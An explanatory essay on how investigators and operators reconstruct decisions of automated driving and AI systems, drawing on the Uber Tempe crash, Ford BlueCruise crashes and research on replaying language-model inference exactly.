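# Explaining the decisions of safety-critical AI to operators and accident investigators

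## What it means to reconstruct a decision

Software trained on data, rather than programmed with handwritten rules, now steers cars on public roads and advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment. When this software is involved in an accident, investigators have to work out why it acted as it did. While it runs, operators may have to decide from moment to moment whether to rely on it. Both need information about a decision that no human made, and providing it draws on accident investigation, law and the branch of computer science called explainable AI. A *decision record* is the data that a system stored about one decision: its inputs, internal state and outputs, with the times and the software version. A *reconstruction* is an account of a past decision based on evidence.

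The Molly problem is a thought experiment about reconstructing a decision. A young girl, Molly, is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her. There are no eyewitnesses, and the question is what should happen next. The Technical University of Munich and ADA Innovation Lab, a British company, devised the case as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, an older puzzle in which a runaway vehicle will kill somebody and the only choice is whom. According to *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a technical report from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, they kept the details sparse so that people would think about the many ways such a collision could happen.

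After a serious accident, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic obliges a human driver to stop and to preserve traces that might help to settle who was responsible. A human driver can also talk. An empty car leaves its data, and the devisers of the problem ran a public survey to find out what people thought those data should contain. Balcombe (2022), who chaired the ITU group on automated driving, presented these answers:

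| What the car should be able to recall | Share of respondents who expect it |
|---|---|
| Time of the collision | 99% |
| Location of the collision | 99% |
| Speed at the point of collision | 98% |
| Whether it took mitigating action | 98% |
| When it took that action | 97% |
| What the action was | 96% |
| Whether it detected Molly | 96% |
| When it detected her | 96% |
| When it identified the risk of collision | 93% |
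| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| When it detected her as a human | 90% |

Of the same respondents, 88% wanted similar recall for near misses, and 73% would prohibit driving by software that lacked it. The exact percentages deserve little weight. AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, a news story about a 2020 ITU summit, mentions about 300 responses to a survey circulated ahead of a panel discussion there, and people who answer such a survey probably care about the subject more than most. Survey answers can also overstate demand. In a related survey on what a car should do after a collision, the ITU report found that people were significantly less willing to pay for the technology than to say they wanted it.

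Still, a 99% result could hold despite considerable bias, and the devices of the time fell far short of what respondents expected. At the 2020 summit, Balcombe said that the "black boxes" for automated cars showed only whether a human or the system was in control and whether either had requested a transfer, so they would hold no information about Molly.

### Five questions about one braking decision

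ITU's *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023) sorts the survey answers under situational awareness, hazard awareness and mitigating action. The answers call for evidence of two things: what the car did and when, and how it interpreted the situation. The survey covered only these two things. Neither shows whether another car will do the same thing to another child, which an investigator also has to find out.

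Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, propose two questions to put to any decision-making algorithm: why did this output happen, and how could it have changed? "How could it have changed" can stand as it is. "Why" is too loose to investigate, since it runs together whether the behaviour is regular and which steps inside the software led to it. With that word split in two, and the survey's questions added, there are five reconstruction questions:

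1. What did the system do, and when?
2. What did it take the situation to be?
3. Would it do the same again?
4. What would have changed the outcome?
5. Which internal steps produced it?

A hypothetical case shows why an investigator needs more than a record of what the system did. Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) brakes but still hits a person. Its log, a running record of times, readings and commands, shows a command for full braking 0.8 seconds before impact. Decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, the car had slowed to about 30 km/h when it hit the person. The log entry is equally consistent with the car having registered nothing until that moment and with it having registered the person earlier and kept going.

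The investigator therefore turns to the list of objects that the perception software, the part that converts sensor data into a description of the surroundings, passed to the rest of the system. An object appears at Molly's position three seconds before impact, with the label "unknown". One second before impact the label changes to "pedestrian". The car had detected something in good time and recognised a person late. (Not every car has such a list. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, contrast modular systems, with separate parts for perception and planning, with *end-to-end* ones, in which a single trained network maps sensor data to control commands. In the latter there may be no label to look up.)

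Engineers can find out whether the late label was a rare event or a regular one by running the same software again on the recorded inputs and state, a procedure known as *replay*. If the car brakes late in 97 runs out of 100 and in time in the other three, the outputs vary on identical recorded input, which is a sign of *non-determinism*, but chance played only a small part in the late braking. If the proportions were reversed, Molly would have met the rare bad run, and the engineers would look for the source of the variation. In either case, replaying the one scene doesn't tell them what it was about the scene that mattered.

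Some of that can be calculated. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it began to brake 8.9 metres short of Molly, so a command about 0.35 seconds earlier would have been just enough. It is harder to establish what would have made the command come earlier. The engineers change one condition at a time and find that when Molly wears a pale coat instead of a dark one, the label changes a second sooner and the car stops in time. That finding is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if some condition had been different.

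This explanation does not show how the coat affected the decision. Perhaps the dark coat gave the camera so little contrast that the network registered no person until the last second. Or perhaps the network had registered a person with moderate confidence, and a later rule withheld the label until the confidence passed 0.9. New training data could address the first fault, while a lower threshold could address the second but would cause more braking for shadows and plastic bags. Someone has to examine the system's internal steps to tell which fault occurred. If the threshold was the cause, the investigation also has to establish why a person chose 0.9.

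### Logs, explanations and faithfulness

The *model* in such a system is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. Its many numerical settings come from training on examples. The log is a by-product of running the model. The format that Balcombe's group later specified shows how much a log differs from an explanation, though people often speak as if a good enough log were one.

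ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) specifies the minimum data needed to judge driving behaviour after the fact. For each object the car detects, the fields include time of measurement, position, velocity, confidence and class. The format mainly covers the system's outputs, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property. The class field is optional, although nine in ten respondents to a survey about a hypothetical crash wanted to know whether the car had detected Molly, the girl it hit, as a human. The classes for people on foot are ordinary pedestrian, road worker and first responder, with none for children. A full record in this format would establish much of what the car did and how it interpreted the situation, but would contain nothing about the system's internal steps.

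To reconstruct a decision, investigators mostly depend on a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the decision. A common example is a map that colours the parts of a camera image by how much they influenced the output. The alternative is to build a system with high *interpretability*, the degree to which a person can follow the computation that produced an output. A person can easily follow a list of ten if-then rules but very little of a large neural network's computation.

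An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. Gilpin and colleagues call this completeness, and they ask for explanations that are both complete and understandable. They give the example of a simple linear formula fitted to the inputs and outputs of a complicated network, which is easy to understand but doesn't accurately describe what happens inside the network.

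They also recount a case from medical imaging in which a classifier had learned to predict cancer very accurately from the resolution of the scanner. If an explanation of one of its verdicts had pointed to a suspicious patch of tissue, a radiologist would have found it convincing, but it would have been false. For an investigator, this is worse than having no explanation, because a convincing false one ends the inquiry. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger raise a similar concern about explanations written by a language model in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*. If the process that generates the text is also opaque, investigators have to check the accuracy of the text as well.

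### Seconds for the operator, months for the investigator

How much explanation is useful depends on who reads it and how long they have. An operator has to decide whether to intervene. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the handover of a car to its driver into a request, which the driver must understand immediately, and the manoeuvre the driver then performs. The handover usually lasts a few seconds, and at 50 km/h the car covers 42 metres in three seconds.

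An operator cannot work through five questions in that time, but can use a short, present-tense version of the question about the situation: has the car detected the child, and what is it about to do? Buiten and colleagues cite a study in which engineers wanted this kind of information from a robot, namely what it believed and what it was trying to do. The aim is *calibrated trust*, reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. An explanation that makes operators more confident in every case does not help, because it also makes them more confident when the system is about to fail. Longer explanations have to come beforehand, for instance as the car approaches a stretch of road it will not be able to handle.

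Molly's car was empty, but it might still have had a remote operator. The 2021 ITU report raises the possibility that a car in doubt could, or should, have stopped and passed control to one. The operator would have had the same few seconds, and only the information the car sent.

Investigators work on a longer timescale. For civil aviation, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists deadlines of 30 days for a preliminary report of the facts and 12 months for a public final report. If the investigation takes longer, investigators must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. In a year, they can replay a decision thousands of times, vary the scene and call in specialists, but they cannot go back and record what the system did not store.

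These needs favour different designs. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, notes that one project may have to explain accidents after they happen, while another that cannot permit any accident may put more weight on predicting what the model will do. For accident investigation, Ward recommends *local* explanations, which concern a single decision. That seems too narrow, because an investigator who explains only one decision cannot say how wide a range of situations would lead the car to do the same again.

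### Prevention and liability

Accident investigators look for causes so that they can be removed. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which governs accident investigation in international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the standard as adding that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". A similar rule applies in the United States to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates highway, rail and air accidents. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, NTSB proceedings have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

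The U.S. Code supports this by barring every part of an NTSB report from civil actions for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter-parts case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The court struck the report and the portions of an expert's declaration that relied on it. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011), however, the barred report is the one containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and the investigator's factual report is a separate document. Recorded facts may therefore be admitted in court even though the Board's account of the cause is barred, and the parties then have to argue the cause themselves.

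Buiten and colleagues explain that a claimant who sues a producer must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, while a claimant who sues a user must generally show that the user breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. In Molly's case, the safety investigator would ask whether a lower threshold would prevent such collisions without causing others. A court would ask whether the threshold of 0.9 was a defect. It would then need the counterfactual for the narrower purpose of deciding whether that defect caused her injuries. If the car would have struck her just as hard at a lower threshold, the defect did not cause them.

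Courts also want information that a safety investigator could treat as background. They may ask for failure rates across the whole fleet and for what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations. These cover what the producer told users before and during operation, and whether the system alerted them to step in at the critical moment. A user who received no warning is in a different legal position from one who ignored a warning, even if the software did the same thing.

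Buiten and colleagues point out that a court can sometimes attribute liability without a detailed understanding of what happened, for example by asking whether the producer tested the system adequately for its environment. If a firm knew that its cars were slow to recognise people in dark coats and sold them anyway, a judge might not need to know which layer of the network was at fault, though the engineers repairing the car would. To keep opacity from becoming an excuse, Buiten and colleagues would require producers who plead that nobody can know what an AI will do to explain how they dealt with its unpredictability.

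### Design choices and the organisation

Even if the inquiry into Molly's accident correctly finds that the threshold was to blame, the most faithful explanation of the model would leave out causes that matter for prevention. Somebody set the threshold at 0.9, perhaps because an earlier version had braked for shadows and passengers complained. Somebody also decided which tests the car had to pass and whether any of them took place at dusk. The company may have received reports of near misses that nobody read.

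Gilpin and colleagues observe that an error in a complex system can arise from an inconsistency between parts that work together, which is much harder to detect than the failure of a single part. Those parts include people, such as the safety driver who noticed Elaine Herzberg too late to prevent an Uber test car from killing her. In its comments on the crash, the 2021 ITU report recommends that organisations plan their road tests around the limits of the humans involved as well as those of the software.

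Evidence on such matters is in documents and people's memories. The IEEE standard P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore covers more than the software when a case goes to litigation. According to Buiten and colleagues, the material should also include the quality management, audit trails, risk assessments and governance of the development process. These records are as useful to safety investigators as to lawyers, but investigators have to request them separately because replaying the car's software will not produce them.

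## What crash records have let investigators establish

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road. The software had been in control for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The software had stored the label it gave each object and the path it predicted for each object. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) used these records to trace most of the software's decision.

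### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The car needed less than half that distance to stop, even within the braking limits of its software. The later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
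|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
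| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

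The predictions were no better when the label lasted long enough for a tracking history to build up. The software gave most labelled objects a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. At 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5 seconds, with some history available, it predicted that Herzberg would move up the left lane beside the car, but she was crossing the lane. The plan at 1.5 seconds was to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward.

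By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking rate faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

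After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only a little unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, within its limits, it would still have hit her at an estimated 30 to 35 mph, because braking force could build up only slowly. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which lowers the estimate to about 22 mph.

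### Logs, design rules and cameras

Most of the timeline comes from named intermediate values (the label, the predicted path and the plan). They show what the car registered, but not why the prediction kept returning to "standing still". The software had reported no sensor or system failure. Investigators needed Uber's account of the design to learn that the software erased an object's tracking history when it changed the label, assigned goals to objects according to their labels, and would not brake hard merely to soften an impact.

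None of these findings required inspecting the weights, the numerical settings inside a trained network. The decisive steps were design rules that an engineer could state in a sentence, applied to values that a person could read. An end-to-end network might not have produced a changing label for investigators to follow.

The method did not fully explain why the software mislabeled Herzberg. The NTSB attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong predicted paths to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. This explains the paths better than the labels, because elsewhere the report says the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks and might even predict a crossing path for them if the label stayed the same. The bicycle may have caused the wrong labels, or the classifier's training data may have contained too few similar scenes. Finding out would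 have required testing the classifier or examining its internal workings.

Because its aim was to prevent future crashes, the NTSB could reasonably leave that question open. It treated misclassification as a limitation to expect in an experimental system and asked how Uber had guarded against it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported encountering people who crossed mid-block, and the company trained its operators for that hazard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

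A camera facing the operator recorded what she was doing. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before impact, for five seconds. She said in an interview that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the software. The tablet's log showed no input from her during the last 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

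The outward-facing cameras were less reliable as evidence of whether the operator could have avoided Herzberg. She appears in the recordings only about two seconds before impact, but a police test suggested that a driver could have seen her earlier. Four days after the crash, police returned to the site at night, under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. Another officer, driving the Uber car at 5 mph, could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

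Simulations supplied some of the counterfactual evidence. Volvo modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's movement to see what its braking system would have done had it not been disabled. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

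Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the newer version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This suggests the software changes would have saved her. Because the test used the newer software, it does not show how consistently the March version would have made the same mistake.

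### What the Ford recorders kept and lost

Two crashes in 2024 left a much less complete record. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. Each Ford had several recorders, and NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what they held.

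| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module: speed, pedals, steering | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module: gaze and one photograph | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| BlueCruise module: detected vehicle, warnings, road images | Nothing | Last 2 seconds |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stopped 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
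| Driver alerts sent to Ford | Two, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact | One, at 26 seconds before impact |

Data from the airbag modules showed that neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The data also showed that emergency braking was switched on but that the cars had never requested it. Both facts matter because a car will fail to brake automatically whether the driver has disabled the system or the system has detected no hazard.

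The San Antonio crash left little record of why the car registered no hazard. The BlueCruise module should have stored whether the sensors detected the Honda, with what confidence, and whether they classified it as moving. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the recording. But police video showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power, and investigators never found out why the recording failed. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at highway speed at night. For San Antonio, it based that conclusion on what such systems can generally do, without any record of what this one detected.

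In the Philadelphia crash, the module recorded a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and well to the right two seconds before impact. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. The module then recorded no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it recorded a stationary one 15 metres away with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five. Emergency braking required a five. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module did not record whether the driver received it.

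The module's two seconds of data were too short to show when the Genesis had changed lanes, so investigators could not determine whether it had blocked the Ford's view of the stopped cars until the last moment. The module also kept data only on the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane, although the Ford's software was tracking others. The saved camera images measured 120 by 160 pixels, too coarse to distinguish lit brake lights from reflections.

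Driver-monitoring data from two crashes show why investigators need more than a system's own rating, which alone would have cleared both drivers. In San Antonio, the software rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the last five seconds, but the gaze data stored with that rating showed him looking mostly at the navigation screen. The NTSB puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and at about a second in another. In Philadelphia, the software rated the driver attentive with high confidence, but its single photograph showed her holding a dark object in front of her. Investigators judged that she had probably been using a phone.

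Investigators needed Ford's help to read much of this data. Police could download the airbag data themselves, but Ford had to decrypt the data from the other modules, and it needed a special tool from the supplier for one of them. According to the NTSB, neither the police nor its own investigators could have established that BlueCruise was on without that help.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when investigators contacted the company. The data its cars transmitted to it did not include whether an airbag had deployed. This gap also distorts the national statistics. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, and most of them began with data transmitted by the car. The NTSB infers that such crashes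 are probably underreported, so the totals cannot be used to determine which company's systems crash most often.

Federal rules do not require carmakers to record how partial automation was operating in a crash. As a result, the NTSB found, critical information remains "inconsistent and inaccessible" to investigators, police, regulators and the carmakers themselves. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, require new cars with these systems to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also recommended requirements for crash data recording. The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford promised "serious consideration" and that NHTSA said it would review them.

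### Who holds the data

In Tempe, too, investigators depended on the company whose product they were examining. Uber supplied the dataset and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. The group that produced the NTSB factual report on the software consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the project and an adviser from Volvo. There were good reasons to include the companies, since their engineers knew the systems best, but both firms had an interest in the result.

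Investigators could check part of the data Uber gave them. Volvo's own modules had separately recorded the car's movements, including its speed of 39 mph, and the NTSB confirmed that the two sets of data agreed. The Volvo modules didn't record object labels or predicted paths, so only Uber's data show, for example, that the software had classified a woman as a bicycle. Nothing suggests that Uber altered its data, which reflected badly on the company.

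The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco shows what can go wrong when a company has a good record of a crash but controls how others learn of that record. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

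Cruise had video of the dragging, and its staff knew about it when they met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that left out the dragging. The omission also hid the software's new decision to move after the car had stopped, which was the part of the crash that most needed explaining.

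*Benavides v. Tesla* was partly a dispute over whether crash data still existed. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. Pedal and speed data can establish whether he was pressing the accelerator, which was central to Tesla's defence because doing so overrides Autopilot's control of speed. But pedal data cannot show whether Autopilot had detected the parked car or the end of the road.

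Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said that it did not have the package. Experts working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer, and Tesla acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, with damages against the company of about $243 million. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, but it allowed the plaintiffs to argue about what the car had detected as well as what the driver had done.

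### Which field answers which question

A decision record is most useful when it includes the stages between the sensors and the controls, as Uber's did. Even a record with all the fields below would show those stages only where the software passes readable values from one part to the next.

| Recorded field | Reconstruction question it helps to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controls: speed, pedals, steering, who was in control | What did the system do, and when? | Neither Ford braked before impact |
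| Sensor data | Would it do the same again? What would have changed the outcome? | Uber could run the crash through newer software |
| Detected objects, with labels and confidence | What did it take the situation to be? | The Philadelphia car registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Predictions | What did it take the situation to be? Which internal steps produced the decision? | Uber's software expected Herzberg to stand still or follow the left lane |
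| Chosen plan, including any action withheld | What did the system do, and when? Which internal steps produced the decision? | Uber's software held back braking for one second |
| Software version | Would it do the same again? | Uber's other Volvo XC90 test cars were running the same version |

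## Running the same decision again

Uber reran the Tempe crash with newer software. If investigators had put the same data through the version the car was using in March, and it had not braked on any run, they would have known that any other Uber car with that version would probably have failed in the same scene. They could also have paused the software at any moment and read values that Uber had not logged.

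Running a decision again works best with *exact replay*, in which the second run matches the first in every bit. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), a report on a debugging tool for Linux programs, explains the principle. Engineers draw a boundary around part of a computer system and record everything that enters it, as well as everything inside it that could turn out differently another time, such as when a signal interrupted the program. When they rerun the program and feed it these recordings, everything inside the boundary repeats, including the contents of memory.

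### What exact replay needs

| What investigators need | Why |
|---|---|
| Weights | They determine what the network computes |
| Code around the network | It contains rules such as Uber's one-second delay |
| Compiled model | The compiler changes the order and rounding of the arithmetic |
| Type of hardware | Different chips round differently |
| Inputs | The network must receive exactly what it received the first time |
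| Stored state | Earlier images, tracked positions or conversation can affect the present decision |
| Timing | Each part of the system acts on whichever reading has reached it |
| Random seeds | They fix the result wherever the software chooses at random |

Stored state is easy to overlook. Uber's software predicted Herzberg's path partly from her earlier positions, so a replay that started two seconds before impact with an empty memory could have produced a different prediction. To avoid this, engineers have to start the replay well before the event or load a saved copy of the memory. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, which draws on two industrial projects, warns that they must first trace where all the data come from. If they miss an outside source, the replay may fail, and if they record data the system can regenerate, the log grows needlessly.

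For a car, the inputs take up most of the space. One uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is 6.2 MB. Eight cameras taking 30 such images a second produce about 1.5 GB a second, or 45 GB in half a minute. Compression shrinks this, but most video compression discards detail, so a network given the compressed copy doesn't get the same input it had on the road. The 120-by-160-pixel images that survived from the Ford in Philadelphia were probably useless for replay for the same reason.

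The rerun does not need the original machine, which matters if a crash destroys it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, the graphics processors on which most large networks run. Different cards of the same type gave identical results when the software, number format and division of work between cards also matched. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several GPU types on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million values matched those from a real GPU. The work concerns checks on AI developers under international agreements, and nobody has shown that it carries over to the chips in cars.

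### Recomputing internal values

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a vector. Take a model with 80 layers whose vectors each contain 8,192 numbers, stored at 2 bytes a number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB for each token

The vectors for an AI agent that works through 100,000 tokens would therefore fill 131 GB. The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, take up 0.4 MB, so the vectors need more than 300,000 times as much space. One vector per layer is a low estimate, because each layer computes many other values. Cankaya describes storing all of them as infeasible.

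Exact replay makes it unnecessary to store the model's vectors. The same model, given the same tokens on the same type of system, computes the same vectors again, and investigators can read whichever ones they want. They do not need the random seed, because the record already shows which tokens the software chose. They can also read the text before deciding which of the 100,000 positions to examine.

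Investigators still need a way to confirm that the replay is exact. Cankaya suggests keeping a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, of one vector near the end of the computation. If the replay produces the same hash, everything that fed into that vector was almost certainly the same too. The drawback is that a hash can only match or fail to match, so a replay with one tiny rounding difference fails in the same way as a replay of the wrong model.

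Storing the probabilities of the most likely tokens would let investigators tell these cases apart. Storing five candidates per position, with 4 bytes to identify each and 2 for its probability, would take 3 MB for all 100,000 tokens. Probabilities are also more sensitive than text to differences between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) refers to earlier work by the same researchers in which the probabilities changed between runs even though the text did not.

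### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate software, the sampler, picks one. At a temperature setting of 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and engineers can repeat the draws by starting the random-number generator from the same seed. But if the probabilities have shifted slightly, the same draw can still select a different token.

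The probabilities can shift because computers round. They store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it computes 1,234 and rounds it to 1,230, then loses the other two 4s in the same way, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,230 from the first pair and 8 from the second, which add up to 1,238 and round to 1,240. Real systems keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers 10,000 times in shuffled order and gets 102 different totals.

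The order of addition can depend on how busy a server is. Servers process requests from many users together in a *batch*, and small GPU programs called kernels divide up the sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two processing units. With one request, the kernel splits the sum between the units so that neither is idle, and it therefore adds the numbers in pairs. With four requests, each unit can take whole sums and add from left to right. The same request can then produce 1,240 on a quiet server and 1,230 on a busy one, whatever the other users' requests contain.

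Parallel timing can also make repeated runs differ. Some kernels use *atomic adds*, which let many processing units add to one running total in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab found that language models normally generate text without atomic adds, although engineers often blame these operations for variation in the models' output. Cankaya found exceptions among models with compressed weights. One such model gave different results on repeated runs with one kernel and identical results with another.

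Timing has larger effects when several programs pass data to one another. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) examines a brake assistant that a car-industry software consortium built as a demonstration, not for use in real cars. Its five components run on two computing platforms. A new camera frame can overwrite an old one before the next component has read it, so the old frame never reaches the braking logic. Over 20 executions, the number of lost frames varied, and so did the component that lost the most. An investigator replaying a system built like this would need a record of which frame each component read, because the camera's output alone does not show it.

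Software updates can also unintentionally change results. Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the internal values of one model by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. A company that uses a model over the internet may never learn that its supplier has made such an update.

### One prompt, a thousand times

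In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured how much a language model's answers vary with random sampling turned off. Its researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born. There, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have had scores so close that rounding could reverse their order. The answers kept diverging after that, because a language model computes each token from all the tokens before it.

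The researchers then replaced the usual kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that batch size caused the variation, although only one prompt and one model were tested. The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

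Both versions of the sentence about Feynman are harmless, but an agent's two almost equally likely outputs could be running a command and asking for permission. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A rounding difference at an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

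### Making servers repeatable

Developers of serving software soon adopted the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%, down from about 62% in the original test.

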